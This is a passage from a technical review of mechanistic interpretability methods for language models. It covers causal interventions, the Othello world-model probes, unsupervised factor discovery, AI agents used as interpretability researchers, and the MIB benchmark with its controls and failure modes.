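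They also worked in the other direction, first listing the circuits within the network and keeping those that computed XOR without error, then looking for logic gates that fitted each circuit's activations. They found many such error-free circuits, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

A hand-built example shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. The first hidden layer counts the ones and zeros in a two-bit input, giving $h_1$ and $h_2$. The second layer computes $g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}((h_1-h_2)/2)$ and $g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}((h_2-h_1)/2)$, and the output is $1 - g_1 - g_2$. If we treat any count above zero as true, the first layer detects "at least one 1" and "at least one 0". If we treat only a count of 2 as true, it detects "both are 1" and "both are 0". Either interpretation gives the right values for the second layer and the output on all four inputs.

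Both readings match the network on every ordinary run, but interventions show that neither is a correct causal model of it. If the base is 1 1 and we copy $h_1$ from 0 0, both counts are 0 and the network outputs 1. The first reading predicts 0, because there is no 1 and no 0. If the base is 0 0 and we copy $h_1$ from 1 1, both counts are 2 and the network again outputs 1, but the second reading predicts 0. The XOR networks are a harder case because two algorithms passed every intervention of this kind.

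Some of this non-uniqueness is harmless. If one layer passes a value to the next, patching either layer should work, and the two locations belong to one explanation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. Finding two different algorithms is a bigger problem, because they are conflicting explanations of how the network reaches its answer.

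How much this matters depends on the purpose. Controlling an answer may require only one explanation that works. Removing an ability requires knowing every way the network can produce it, and predicting behaviour on new inputs requires knowing where the candidate algorithms differ.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, match claims to evidence using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. The first level is about association, the second is about the effects of interventions, and the third is about what would have happened in a particular case. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

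| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier predicts refusal from a layer's activations | The layer contains information about refusal | The model uses that information |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening there affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or it also controls refusal on new kinds of prompt |
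| A change to the activations would have made the model refuse one harmful prompt that it answered | The change would have worked on that prompt | The change would work on other prompts |

They apply the same reasoning to steering. A steering vector controls a behaviour, but it may combine several concepts or act through a route the model doesn't normally use. To claim that the model has a corresponding variable, researchers should also show that the vector works on other kinds of text, has few unrelated effects, and combines properly with other interventions.

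If patching a component changes the answer, the patch was sufficient to change it. This doesn't show that the component was necessary, or that no other component could have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues place necessity at the third level because it concerns what would have happened without the component on a particular input. They consider such claims hard to verify, which seems too pessimistic for a single run of a language model, because an experimenter can repeat the same prompt with the component removed. It is harder to decide what else to hold fixed, since other heads may compensate, and to extend the result to other prompts.

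In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half were worded in ways that could suggest more than the evidence supported. Typical examples were patching results that researchers described with "encodes" or "the circuit". The figure depends on how Joshi and colleagues interpreted such terms, which other researchers may use more loosely, so it doesn't mean that half the findings were wrong.

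By these standards, a high IIA is evidence about the network and the map together. It supports the claim that an experimenter can use that map to change the network's output in the way the algorithm predicts, on the kinds of input tested. It doesn't establish that the network follows the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

Joshi and colleagues also stress that the available interventions limit which explanations researchers can tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. In the digit circuit, no patch made through the map can distinguish the circuit from the two-variable algorithm. Changing $D_1$ directly can, because this leaves the circuit's output the same, whereas under the algorithm changing $B_1$ would always reverse the answer.

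## Searching without a hypothesis

Methods that need no hypothesis, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and neighbor distance minimization, only find patterns in activations. Causal tests need someone to propose a variable first, so they can miss variables nobody has thought of, and they can fail to reveal the error in a guess that is nearly right.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

The best-known example is a network that seemed to represent an Othello board non-linearly. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model on lists of legal moves, without giving it the rules or the board. They trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations.

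Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" classified at most 75% of squares correctly, while non-linear ones reached almost 99%. Kenneth Li and colleagues also changed the activations until a non-linear probe classified the disc on one square differently. The model's predicted moves then mostly fitted the changed board, which is causal evidence that the model uses the disc colours to predict moves.

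Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, asked instead whether each disc belonged to the player about to move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy. Adding one of the probe's directions to the residual stream was enough to change a disc's owner, which cut the average number of wrong move predictions from 2.72 to 0.10. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) replicated the probe results and explained that the model would use this variable because a move's legality depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent.

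A small calculation shows why the linear probes for colour failed. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then the product $mt$, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. If the model stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions, no weighted sum of them gives the right colour in all four cases. A non-linear probe can recover the colour accurately by multiplying them, even if the model never computes it.

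Intervening on colours left an average of 0.12 errors, almost as few as the 0.10 for "mine" and "yours", so a causal test alone would not have shown that the researchers had chosen the less natural variable. The "mine" and "yours" variable was also incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that the model separately represents which discs the last move flipped, and that changing this information changes its predictions. Late in the game, the model often determined the legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the whole board.

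### Factors behind many neurons

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the variables from how neurons influence one another. They assume that neurons affect one another through a much smaller number of hidden variables, called factors. Each factor depends on some neurons and influences others.

Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 influence neurons 4, 5 and 6 through two factors, A and B:

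| Neuron | Factors it feeds | Neurons it influences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4, 5 |
| 2 | A and B | 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | B | 5, 6 |

We can work out the middle column from the last column alone. Neuron 2's list combines the other two lists, and neither of those contains a smaller list, so each of these two shorter lists must be everything that one factor influences. This works because neuron 1 feeds only A and neuron 3 feeds only B. Saulus and colleagues call such neurons anchors. They also require each factor to have an anchor on the output side, here neuron 4 for A and neuron 6 for B.

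They prove three main results for systems with this structure:

- The model made of factors is a causal abstraction of the neurons. If an experimenter fixes any set of neurons at constant values, a matching change to the factor model predicts the resulting factors.
- If every factor has both kinds of anchor, the pattern of influence between neurons determines which neurons each factor connects to.
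- If each factor is also a weighted sum of its input neurons, the data determine its values up to a change of scale and offset. Without a restriction of this kind, any one-to-one relabelling of a factor's values fits equally well.

Relabelling can't mix two factors, so if "whose disc" and "whose turn" were separate factors in the Othello model, this method could not return the disc's colour, which is their product.

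The interventions in the first result only fix neurons at constants. Fixing one neuron changes how a factor depends on the rest of the system, but it usually doesn't set the factor to a chosen value, because other neurons feed the factor too. Recovering the connections doesn't require any particular set of interventions. Romain Lopez and colleagues showed earlier that ordinary observations are enough if each factor has at least two input neurons, no unmeasured variable affects several neurons, and every causal influence leaves a statistical trace.

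Saulus and colleagues trained models on both ordinary and intervened data from artificial systems with 16 to 128 variables. The learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when the steps into or out of the factors were linear, and 0.63 when both steps were non-linear.

They also trained five small networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, to tell whether a number below a million is divisible by 6. With three factors, the method found one whose average correlation with evenness was 0.80. On a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, divisibility by 3 scored only 0.32, though irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14. The networks may not have used divisibility by 3. Saulus and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether changing a learned factor changes a network's answers.

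They didn't study a language model, and several of the assumptions look doubtful there. Nearly every neuron in a transformer can slightly influence nearly every later one, so a table like the one above would list almost all later neurons in every row, with no short lists to read off. A practical method could ignore weak influences, but the uniqueness proof provides no threshold for doing so. Backup heads can also hide a real influence by compensating. The anchor assumption is more plausible, since it allows most neurons to serve many factors as long as each factor has a few neurons of its own. Users must also choose the number of factors in advance, and the theory assumes they choose correctly.

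### States that several continuations use

Another approach is to ask which differences between internal states matter for what the model might have to do next. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, call their version "forked futures". It works as follows:

1. Give the model a text that describes some situation, such as the contents of a few memory registers, and store its hidden state $h$.
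2. Continue the same text with many different instructions, such as reading a register, increasing it or comparing it with another.
3. Record the model's output distribution $\sigma_k(h)$ for each instruction $k$. Together these distributions are the state's future signature.
4. Train encoders that compress $h$ into a short code, and decoders that rebuild a state $\hat{h}$ from the code. Measure how much the signature changes:

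$$\mathrm{FSD}(h, \hat{h}) = \mathbb{E}_k\big[\mathrm{JS}\big(\sigma_k(h)\,\|\,\sigma_k(\hat{h})\big)\big]$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The model reaches $h$ before it receives the instruction, so $h$ can't contain information about which instruction will follow. Two states that give the same answer now can still have different signatures. For example, two sets of registers might both return 5 when read but different values after a move instruction.

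In Othello, a position and its colour-reversed twin, with the other player to move, allow the same moves now and after any continuation. An accurate model would therefore give them the same signature, even if nobody had proposed classifying discs as "mine" and "theirs". Someone would still have to notice what the matching positions had in common. Exact twins are also rare in real games because they have the same number of discs, which determines whose turn it is unless a player has passed.

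Ma and colleagues compared four designs. "Shared" uses one code for every instruction, "Local" uses a separate code for each, "Mixture" combines the two, and "Distributed" spreads the information over several parts. They scored each design by description length, which combines its prediction errors on new data with a penalty for complexity, so lower is better. Shared scored best, with 1.29 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.19 on Llama-3-8B. Local was next, with 1.51 and 1.48.

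This advantage comes almost entirely from simplicity, since all four designs preserved the signatures about equally well. None preserved them closely, with an average divergence of about 0.34 out of a maximum of 0.69 or 1, depending on the unit. A short description of a state is weak evidence about how the model works if it only roughly reproduces the model's responses.

The interventions are better evidence. When Ma and colleagues inserted a shared code from one text into another, the result matched the source's state in 91% of trials, compared with 72% for local codes. About 88% of the unrelated details stayed the same. Blocking the paths associated with the code removed 75% of the effect on the target, while blocking comparable paths removed 15%. The codes worked less well between different kinds of task, such as relation graphs and programs.

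They also ran the method blind on 16 small transformers, each built with one of the four designs, and it identified the design correctly in 14. It wrongly labelled one of the 12 networks without a shared code as "Shared", a rate of 8% against their target of at most 5%. Twelve networks are too few to estimate this rate well.

The method doesn't need a guess about the state, but researchers still have to choose the instructions. If two states differ only in ways that none of the instructions reveal, the method treats them as the same. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that adding instructions could split a state that their current set treats as one.

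### Finding where a hypothesis fails

Researchers often have a hypothesis that is partly right. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 78% might mean that the hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate these cases in four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
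2. Find a candidate location for the variable, for example with distributed alignment search (DAS).
3. Patch between every pair of inputs in both directions. Link two inputs if both patches give the predicted answer, then look for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. These groups are the "buckets".
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, and use it to work out what distinguishes the buckets.

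Their main example is a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute $(o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$, where each $o$ is true or false. They began with a causal model that contained only the final answer. Using DAS, they found an early location where this variable had an IIA of about 78%. The inputs there fell into two buckets, depending on whether $o_1 \land o_2$ was true.

The split makes sense if the location actually holds $o_3$. When $o_1 \land o_2$ is false, the answer equals $o_3$, so copying $o_3$ has the same effect as copying the answer. When $o_1 \land o_2$ is true, the answer is always true, so patching $o_3$ changes nothing. The predictions fail only when the base and source inputs come from different buckets. If the three inputs are independent and each is true half the time, a location that held exactly $o_3$ would have an IIA of 81%, close to the observed value.

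Li and colleagues then added $o_1 \land o_2$ as a variable and repeated the process, which separated $o_1$ from $o_2$. The resulting hierarchy also distinguished the model's method from the equivalent formula $(o_1 \lor o_3) \land (o_2 \lor o_3)$. This is useful because several algorithms often fit the same network. However, the researchers already knew the three basic variables, so they had an obvious list of labels to try on the buckets.

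One experiment tested whether Gemma-2-2B-Instruct retrieves an item from a list of ten by its position. Only 24% of input pairs were linked, and the main bucket mostly contained questions about the first three items and the last one. The hypothesis worked well in that bucket, and a classifier using SAE features could select new inputs on which IIA was 98%. An earlier study had found the same weakness at the other positions by hand. The lookback experiments couldn't have revealed it because each story had only two characters.

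A bucket can also score well for a trivial reason. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace in Llama 3.1 8B that encodes the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was 14% overall, but about 98% within buckets of mostly English-speaking or mostly Spanish-speaking cities. Patching "English" over "English" shouldn't change the answer, so the high score is little evidence that the subspace controls language. The experiment is useful because it shows that the subspace fails when the languages differ.

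Bucketing would probably have exposed the Othello mistake. If researchers had patched a "mine or theirs" direction from one position to another, expecting it to encode colour, their predictions would have held when both positions had the same player to move and failed otherwise. Comparing the two buckets would then have suggested that the missing variable was whose turn it was.

### AI agents as researchers

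Bucketing shows where a hypothesis fails, but people still have to think of a better one. Several groups have given that job to AI agents, which propose an explanation, write code to test it and revise it. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that a few rounds of revision produced better descriptions of features than a single attempt, but that weaker language models often failed to refine their hypotheses.

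*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 84 small transformers with known algorithms. The agent received the relevant components and had to explain them. With the best language model for each measure, it put 79% of components in the right one of five categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category, and correctly described 83% of the tasks. Its detailed descriptions of the components were less accurate, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

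Testing hypotheses was harder than proposing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors. Claude Code, a general coding agent that didn't follow the researchers' fixed procedure, intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases, yet it identified the tasks as often as the researchers' agent did. A correct description of a task is therefore poor evidence that an agent has tested the mechanism. On a ten-component arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, the researchers' agent explained eight components correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only one with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

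Published circuits make worse tests because the agents may have memorized the answers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations with those from six published analyses. The agent did about as well as the same model reading a fixed set of results once. But Claude could also list the heads in GPT-2's indirect object identification circuit, with their roles, without running any experiments. Memorization didn't fully explain the agent's performance, since accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced most of the experimental signal with shuffled results. The published answers weren't always reliable either. One head labeled a "previous-token head" attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases on ordinary text.

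In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the best SAE feature for a given concept among 131,072 candidates. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts. Agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond only to the concept (92.9 against 98.9), but their features were much worse at steering the model (31.5 against 57.8). The agents could measure activations but couldn't test steering before submitting a feature, so they faced the same problem as any correlational search. Their scores broadly followed their general ability, which suggests that they will improve with better models.

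*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) presents a more open-ended system that generates its own hypotheses from a database of 13,000 studies. The system investigated how Pythia-1B answers when someone in the prompt holds a false belief. Removing one attention head cut the model's accuracy at reporting that belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the true fact was still 71%. Removing a group of other heads cut accuracy on the fact from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief to 100%. Wang and colleagues interpret the single head as handling other people's beliefs and the group as handling the model's own. A simpler possibility is that the group stops the model from copying whatever the prompt states.

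These studies measure how well agents explain the components or find the concepts they are given, but none reports how often an agent's new hypotheses about mediators are correct. According to the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, current mechanistic tools give interpretability agents no clear advantage over studying a model's behaviour alone.

### New variables and new kinds of unit

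"Mine" and "theirs" were new variables, but the unit was an ordinary direction in activation space. Bucketing can lead to similar discoveries because it may reveal that a variable is missing, but researchers then look for it with DAS or another existing method. Agents that search an SAE dictionary can only return one of its entries, and agents that explain circuits start from a list of heads and MLPs. *Mechanist* has a library of 32 existing methods. An agent that writes its own code could in principle define a new kind of unit, though none of these studies reports one.

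The factors of Saulus and colleagues and the shared states of Ma and colleagues are more promising, because both groups define them by what they affect rather than by their shape. A factor can be a non-linear function of neurons in several layers, much like the multi-layer groups that Mueller and colleagues propose. But Ma and colleagues choose among four designs that compress a single hidden state, and Saulus and colleagues have studied only very small networks. Researchers would also have to examine how a network computes a factor before counting it as a new kind of unit. If a network computed the colour of an Othello disc by multiplying the values along two directions and then used the result, the factor would be that product, which is neither a direction nor a subspace of the activations that hold the two inputs.

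## Comparing kinds of unit on the same tests

Most studies of a new unit use their own prompts, models and metrics, so we can't compare a subspace that reaches 90% in one paper with a set of neurons that reaches 80% in another. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has fixed tasks, four open models and a public leaderboard. One part scores circuits, and the other scores how well a method isolates a causal variable.

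### Five kinds of unit on one scale

To put different units on one scale, MIB splits every method into an alignment map, which the benchmark calls a featurizer, and a choice of coordinates. The experimenter then patches the chosen coordinates from the source run into the base run. The score is usually interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The five baselines differ only in their map and their choice:

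| Unit | Coordinates | Which ones the experimenter copies |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | The activation as it is | All of them |
| Neurons | The activation as it is | Those that a trained mask selects |
| Principal components | Perpendicular directions, ordered by how much activations vary along them | Those that a trained mask selects |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features | Entries of a public SAE's dictionary | Those that a trained mask selects |
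| Learned subspace | A rotation trained by distributed alignment search (DAS) | The first $k$ |

A mask gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, and training pushes these weights towards 0 or 1. Masks and DAS both use the causal model's predicted answers as training labels. But a mask can only select from the directions it is given, while DAS can also rotate them.

That puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because they weren't trained to isolate a named variable. The SAE patch also keeps the base run's reconstruction error, so any part of the variable in that error stays unchanged. DAS is at a disadvantage too, because it is limited to 16 dimensions for some variables, whereas training doesn't penalise large masks.

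The "neurons" in this comparison are coordinates of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues argued for MLP neurons, which these baselines don't include.

### One trial with the carry

One of the benchmark's variables is the carry in two-digit addition. In the causal model, the carry is 1 if the two ones digits add up to 10 or more, and the model adds it to the tens digits. In one trial, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The base has a carry, because 7 + 5 = 12, and the source doesn't. If we keep the base but set its carry to 0, the ones digit is still 2 and the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the causal model answers 32. The language model's answer after the patch depends on what the copied coordinates hold:

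| What the copied coordinates hold | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 42, the base's own answer |
| The source's whole answer | 77 |
| The tens digit of the source's answer | 72 |
| Only the carry | 32 |

This trial separates the four possibilities well, but not every trial does. Half of MIB's pairs are random. In the other half, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, the two sums always differ in the carry but have the same ones digit in their answers. Without its carry, 17 + 75 would give 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71, so a patch that copies that answer's tens digit, or the whole answer, also passes.

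### Scores and their floors

At each layer, the researchers try a few token positions and keep the best result. The table gives the mean over layers for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, with the best single layer in brackets. "Answer order" is the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question about an object's colour. The last three columns come from RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark about cities, which is included in MIB. The bottom row comes from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), in which Muratore and Mathis patched random subspaces of the same size as those in DAS.

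| Unit | Answer order | Carry | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned subspace (DAS) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Masked neurons | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Masked principal components | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Masked SAE features | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Full vector | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
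| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 62 (62) | 51 (51) | 56 (57) |

Even a perfect method may average below 100% across layers, because some layers may not hold the variable. Reporting only the best layer's score avoids this problem but favours lucky results, since that score is the highest of many.

The random row matters because an intervention that does nothing still scores above zero. For answer order, a third of the pairs change only the option letters. The right position stays the same, so the causal model predicts the base's answer, and doing nothing scores 33%. For the carry, about half of the random pairs need no change and all the non-random pairs need one, so doing nothing scores about 25%. In RAVEL, half of the questions ask about an attribute other than the patched one, and their answers should stay the same. Doing nothing gets all of those right, as well as the questions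 about the patched attribute when both cities have the same value for it.

DAS closes about two-thirds of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score for answer order, but only a seventh for a city's country. The SAE features average 64, 50 and 55 on RAVEL, while random subspaces average 62, 51 and 56. The SAE features pull ahead only at their best layers, and even there not for language. Copying the full vector scores below the baseline because it also changes the attributes that should stay fixed.

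Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons as units for known variables. Their results support this for the public SAEs they tested, on variables that somebody had already named. The benchmark doesn't test whether SAEs are good at suggesting variables.

The best carry score, 65%, is little evidence of a carry variable. When Mueller and colleagues scored the two kinds of pair separately on Llama, the DAS subspace failed completely on the random pairs. They think it holds the tens digit of the answer, which is enough to pass the other pairs. A subspace with only that digit would score a little above 50% overall. On Gemma-2-2B, which reads each digit as a separate token, the scores are close to chance.

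Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form such as an onion representation. The first explanation fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama adds numbers on circles, a procedure that needs no carry. If the models have no carry variable, better units would not raise this score much, and a method that did raise it a lot would deserve suspicion.

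### Results since the benchmark's release

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a shared task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises it. Only one team entered the part on causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. The "non-linear" extension adds a small MLP and a tanh function, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, while the "orthogonal" extension adds only the tanh.

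| Llama 3.1 8B | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Answer order | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

The gains on RAVEL are large, but they don't come from the MLP, since the simpler version did equally well. Arad and colleagues say more controls are needed to show that these maps find variables already in the model rather than learn new ones. They add that the team applied the MLP only during training, which should limit what it can compute during a test. The obvious control, training the same maps on an untrained copy of Llama, is missing.

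The 2026 results mostly change how researchers search for a unit, not which kind of unit they search for. Muratore and Mathis still train a linear subspace, but without an algorithm that computes every expected answer. They list the answers that a variable can produce, such as the four option letters, and take the target from the model's own probabilities on the source prompt. For answer order on Llama, their method scored 80 (91). Its small lead over DAS came from more data and longer training. When data and training length were matched at one layer of Gemma, it scored 90.2% and DAS scored 91.7%. On RAVEL it trailed DAS throughout. In November 2026 the official leaderboard still had no entry for arithmetic.

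In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) looked for coordinates that, when patched, change the output in the same way as changing the variable in the causal model. On multiple choice with Gemma, principal components selected this way came within 3.5 percentage points of DAS. In MIB, masked principal components averaged 52 (81) for answer order on the same model, compared with 77 (93) for DAS. Mueller and colleagues had suspected that about 100 examples were too few to compute good components. Chang and colleagues also tuned the patching strength, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a unit's low ranking in MIB can be due as much to the selection method as to the unit itself.

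The main new kind of unit is the mixture of factor analyzers from Shafran and colleagues. It beat masked neurons in five of six RAVEL comparisons and nearly matched them on answer order with Gemma.

### What the benchmark leaves out

An alignment map in MIB acts on a single activation, so the test for causal variables cannot evaluate matches between queries and keys, weight components, or operations that span several layers. The largest model tested has 8 billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues also exclude every prompt the model answers wrongly, so the benchmark doesn't test explanations of how mistakes arise.

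When a model makes mistakes, it matters whether a subspace is trained on the model's answers or the correct ones. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on school science questions, including some that Gemma got wrong, and patched between questions. When Gemma had got the source question wrong, the patched model repeated that wrong answer 86% of the time if the subspace was trained on the model's own probabilities, and 72% if it was trained on the correct answers.

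MIB's other part, on circuits, compares whole components with the connections between them. It measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1 across many circuit sizes, so lower is better. For arithmetic on Llama, the best method that selects connections scored 0.00, the best that selects components scored 0.18, and random circuits scored 0.75. Components score worse partly because including one counts as including all of its outgoing connections. Researchers can find almost exactly which connections Llama needs for addition, but they can't find the carry variable that a textbook method would use.

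Mueller and colleagues' survey of mediators also lists generality and selectivity among its criteria for a good unit, and MIB measures little of either. MIB's hidden test set for indirect object identification has new names and objects, but the sentences have the same form. Only RAVEL tests whether other variables stay fixed, and it tests just two for each city.

### Further tests and the errors they catch

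A random control should have the same size and location as the proposed unit, so that it shows when a score comes from the design of the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends comparing against random components of equal size both when removing a unit and when keeping only that unit. Without this control, accuracy can be badly misleading on indirect object identification. Changing the variable for the identity of the repeated name shouldn't change the answer, so doing nothing scores 100% and a random subspace 99.4%. MIB therefore scores this task by the squared error in the logit difference. On that measure, doing nothing gives an error of 5.39, a random subspace 3.69, and the published DAS result 2.08.

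Tests on new kinds of input can expose a unit that holds something that only coincides with the variable in the training pairs, as the tens digit did with the carry. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces for answer order on questions with capital letters as labels, then changed the labels. With lowercase letters in both prompts, every patch worked. Patches from a source with digit labels into a question with letter labels worked in 92–96% of trials. But when the base question had digit labels, patches worked in only 45–49% of trials, compared with about 32% without a patch, even though Gemma answers such questions correctly 95% of the time. The subspace seems to hold the position regardless of the source's labels, but Gemma must also use other information when it answers with a digit. Subspaces found with DAS showed the same pattern, so the limit isn't specific to one method.

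Testing for side effects can show that a unit holds much else besides the variable, as RAVEL's tests do for the full vector. Another check is to repeat the search with arbitrary labels and subtract the resulting score from the original. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark with 29 grammar tasks, includes this control. In its published results, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. After they subtracted the control, DAS beat whole-activation patching on the typical task only in the two smallest of nine models. They also found that CausalGym's code had swapped the base and source token positions, which affected 19 tasks. With this fixed, several simpler methods scored almost as high as whole-activation patching on those tasks, though DAS remained ahead.

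To rule out dormant pathways, researchers need evidence of native use. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a cheap check that needs no training:

1. Patch the whole activation at the same place and measure the effect. Then patch it together with another part of the sentence at the same layer, and subtract the effect of patching that other part alone. Take the larger of the two numbers.
2. Divide the learned unit's effect by this number. If the ratio is reliably above 1, don't count the excess as stronger evidence for the unit.
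3. If this number isn't reliably above zero but the learned unit's effect is, don't conclude that the model uses that place.

They also freeze the attention patterns to see how much of the effect depends on later heads attending differently. An accuracy score such as MIB's can hide an excessive effect, because two patches that both get every trial right score the same even if one moves the logits three times as far. A larger effect than the whole activation's is only a warning sign, since a real variable can also have one. Swapping everything *except* the unit, as Chen and colleagues did for operations, tests more directly whether the network natively uses the unit, and adversarial removals do something similar for weight components.

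### States the model never reaches

A patch combines parts of two activations, and the result may be unlike anything the model produces by itself. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues prove that for any natural region other than a box aligned with the axes, patching single coordinates can produce an activation outside it. They also found that three common methods moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with an SAE, and patching with Boundless DAS.

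Some of these departures are harmless. An unnatural value along a direction changes nothing if later layers don't use that direction, and its size doesn't matter if they depend only on its sign. But a patch can mislead if it produces the expected answer through a mechanism the model never uses otherwise.

A small network from the same paper shows how this happens. It answers "A" if any of its three hidden units is active. The third unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is zero on all four. The average difference between the classes is (½, ½, 0, −½). Adding it to the first B activation gives (½, ½, 1, −½), which raises the third unit to ½ and leaves the other two at zero. The network now answers "A", as predicted, but only because the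 third unit is active, which never happens on natural inputs.

The same kind of patch can also look harmless in one context and produce an unrelated answer in another. Researchers can't test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far a patch moves activations from natural ones and repeating the patch in several contexts.

They also offer a partial remedy, which is to add a penalty while training DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations in which the variables have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In an artificial task, applying the penalty only to the variables' own subspaces made the rotation work better on classes left out of training. Bringing patched activations closer to natural ones lowers the risk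 of a hidden route but doesn't rule one out.

Researchers also cannot reject every unnatural state, because a correct patch can produce one. In the carry trial, it would leave the model with the ones digits 7 and 5 and no carry, a combination that no addition problem produces. Any test that changes one variable while holding its causes fixed can produce such a combination. A more reasonable standard is to include some trials in which the intended combination occurs naturally and check that the unit works there too.

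The table shows which of these tests researchers have run on each kind of unit. A dash means the main studies of that unit report no such test. Only learned subspaces have an entry in every column, and those entries come from different variables and models, so no single subspace has passed all five.

| Kind of unit | Matched control | New kinds of input | Side effects | Native use | Natural states |
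|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Removing the rest of the same MLP | – | RAVEL; sums outside a neuron's rule | Removal lowers accuracy | – |
| SAE features | Random dictionaries; other features of similar strength | – | RAVEL | Deletion, often with small effects | Distance measured for rebuilt activations |
| Learned subspaces | Random subspaces of equal size | Other languages; new answer labels | RAVEL | Comparison with the whole activation, which they often exceed | Distance measured; partial remedy |
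| Curves and regions | Straight route between the same points | – | RAVEL for regions; the other coordinate of a grid for surfaces | – | More natural outputs along curves; number circles enlarged tenfold |
| Query-key matches | Random subspaces in small models | – | – | Weakening a match changes the answer | – |
| Parameter components | Removing random components | – | Ordinary text | Removal, including adversarial removal | – |
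| Operations | Control patches on new fields | New fields in a record | – | Swapping the rest of the activation | – |
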